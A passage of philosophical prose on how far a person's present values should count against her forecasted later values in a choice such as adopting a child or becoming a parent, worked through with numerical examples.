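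Even a perfect forecast would leave open how much Ben's present values should count against his later ones, as Villiger says, and philosophers who have proposed answers, including Isaacs and Pettigrew, disagree. But a forecast can show whether the disagreement matters in a particular case. In the earlier adoption example, where adopting was worth 4 by the person's present values and 8 by her later ones, and not adopting was worth 6, she should adopt only if her present values have a weight below one half. If the forecast for her later values were 20 instead of 8, she should adopt unless her present values had a weight of 7/8 or more. If adopting were already worth 7 to her now, she should adopt whatever the weights. (All this requires her present and later numbers to be on the same scale.)

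The problem is worse if each choice would make her glad she had made it. Suppose that as a parent she would value parenthood at 9 and a childless life at 3, but if she stayed childless she would come to value the childless life at 8 and parenthood at 4. She could compare the 9 with the 8 and have the child, or she could ignore both future valuations and go by her present values, which might favour either life. A perfect forecast would give her all these numbers, but she would still have to decide which should count.
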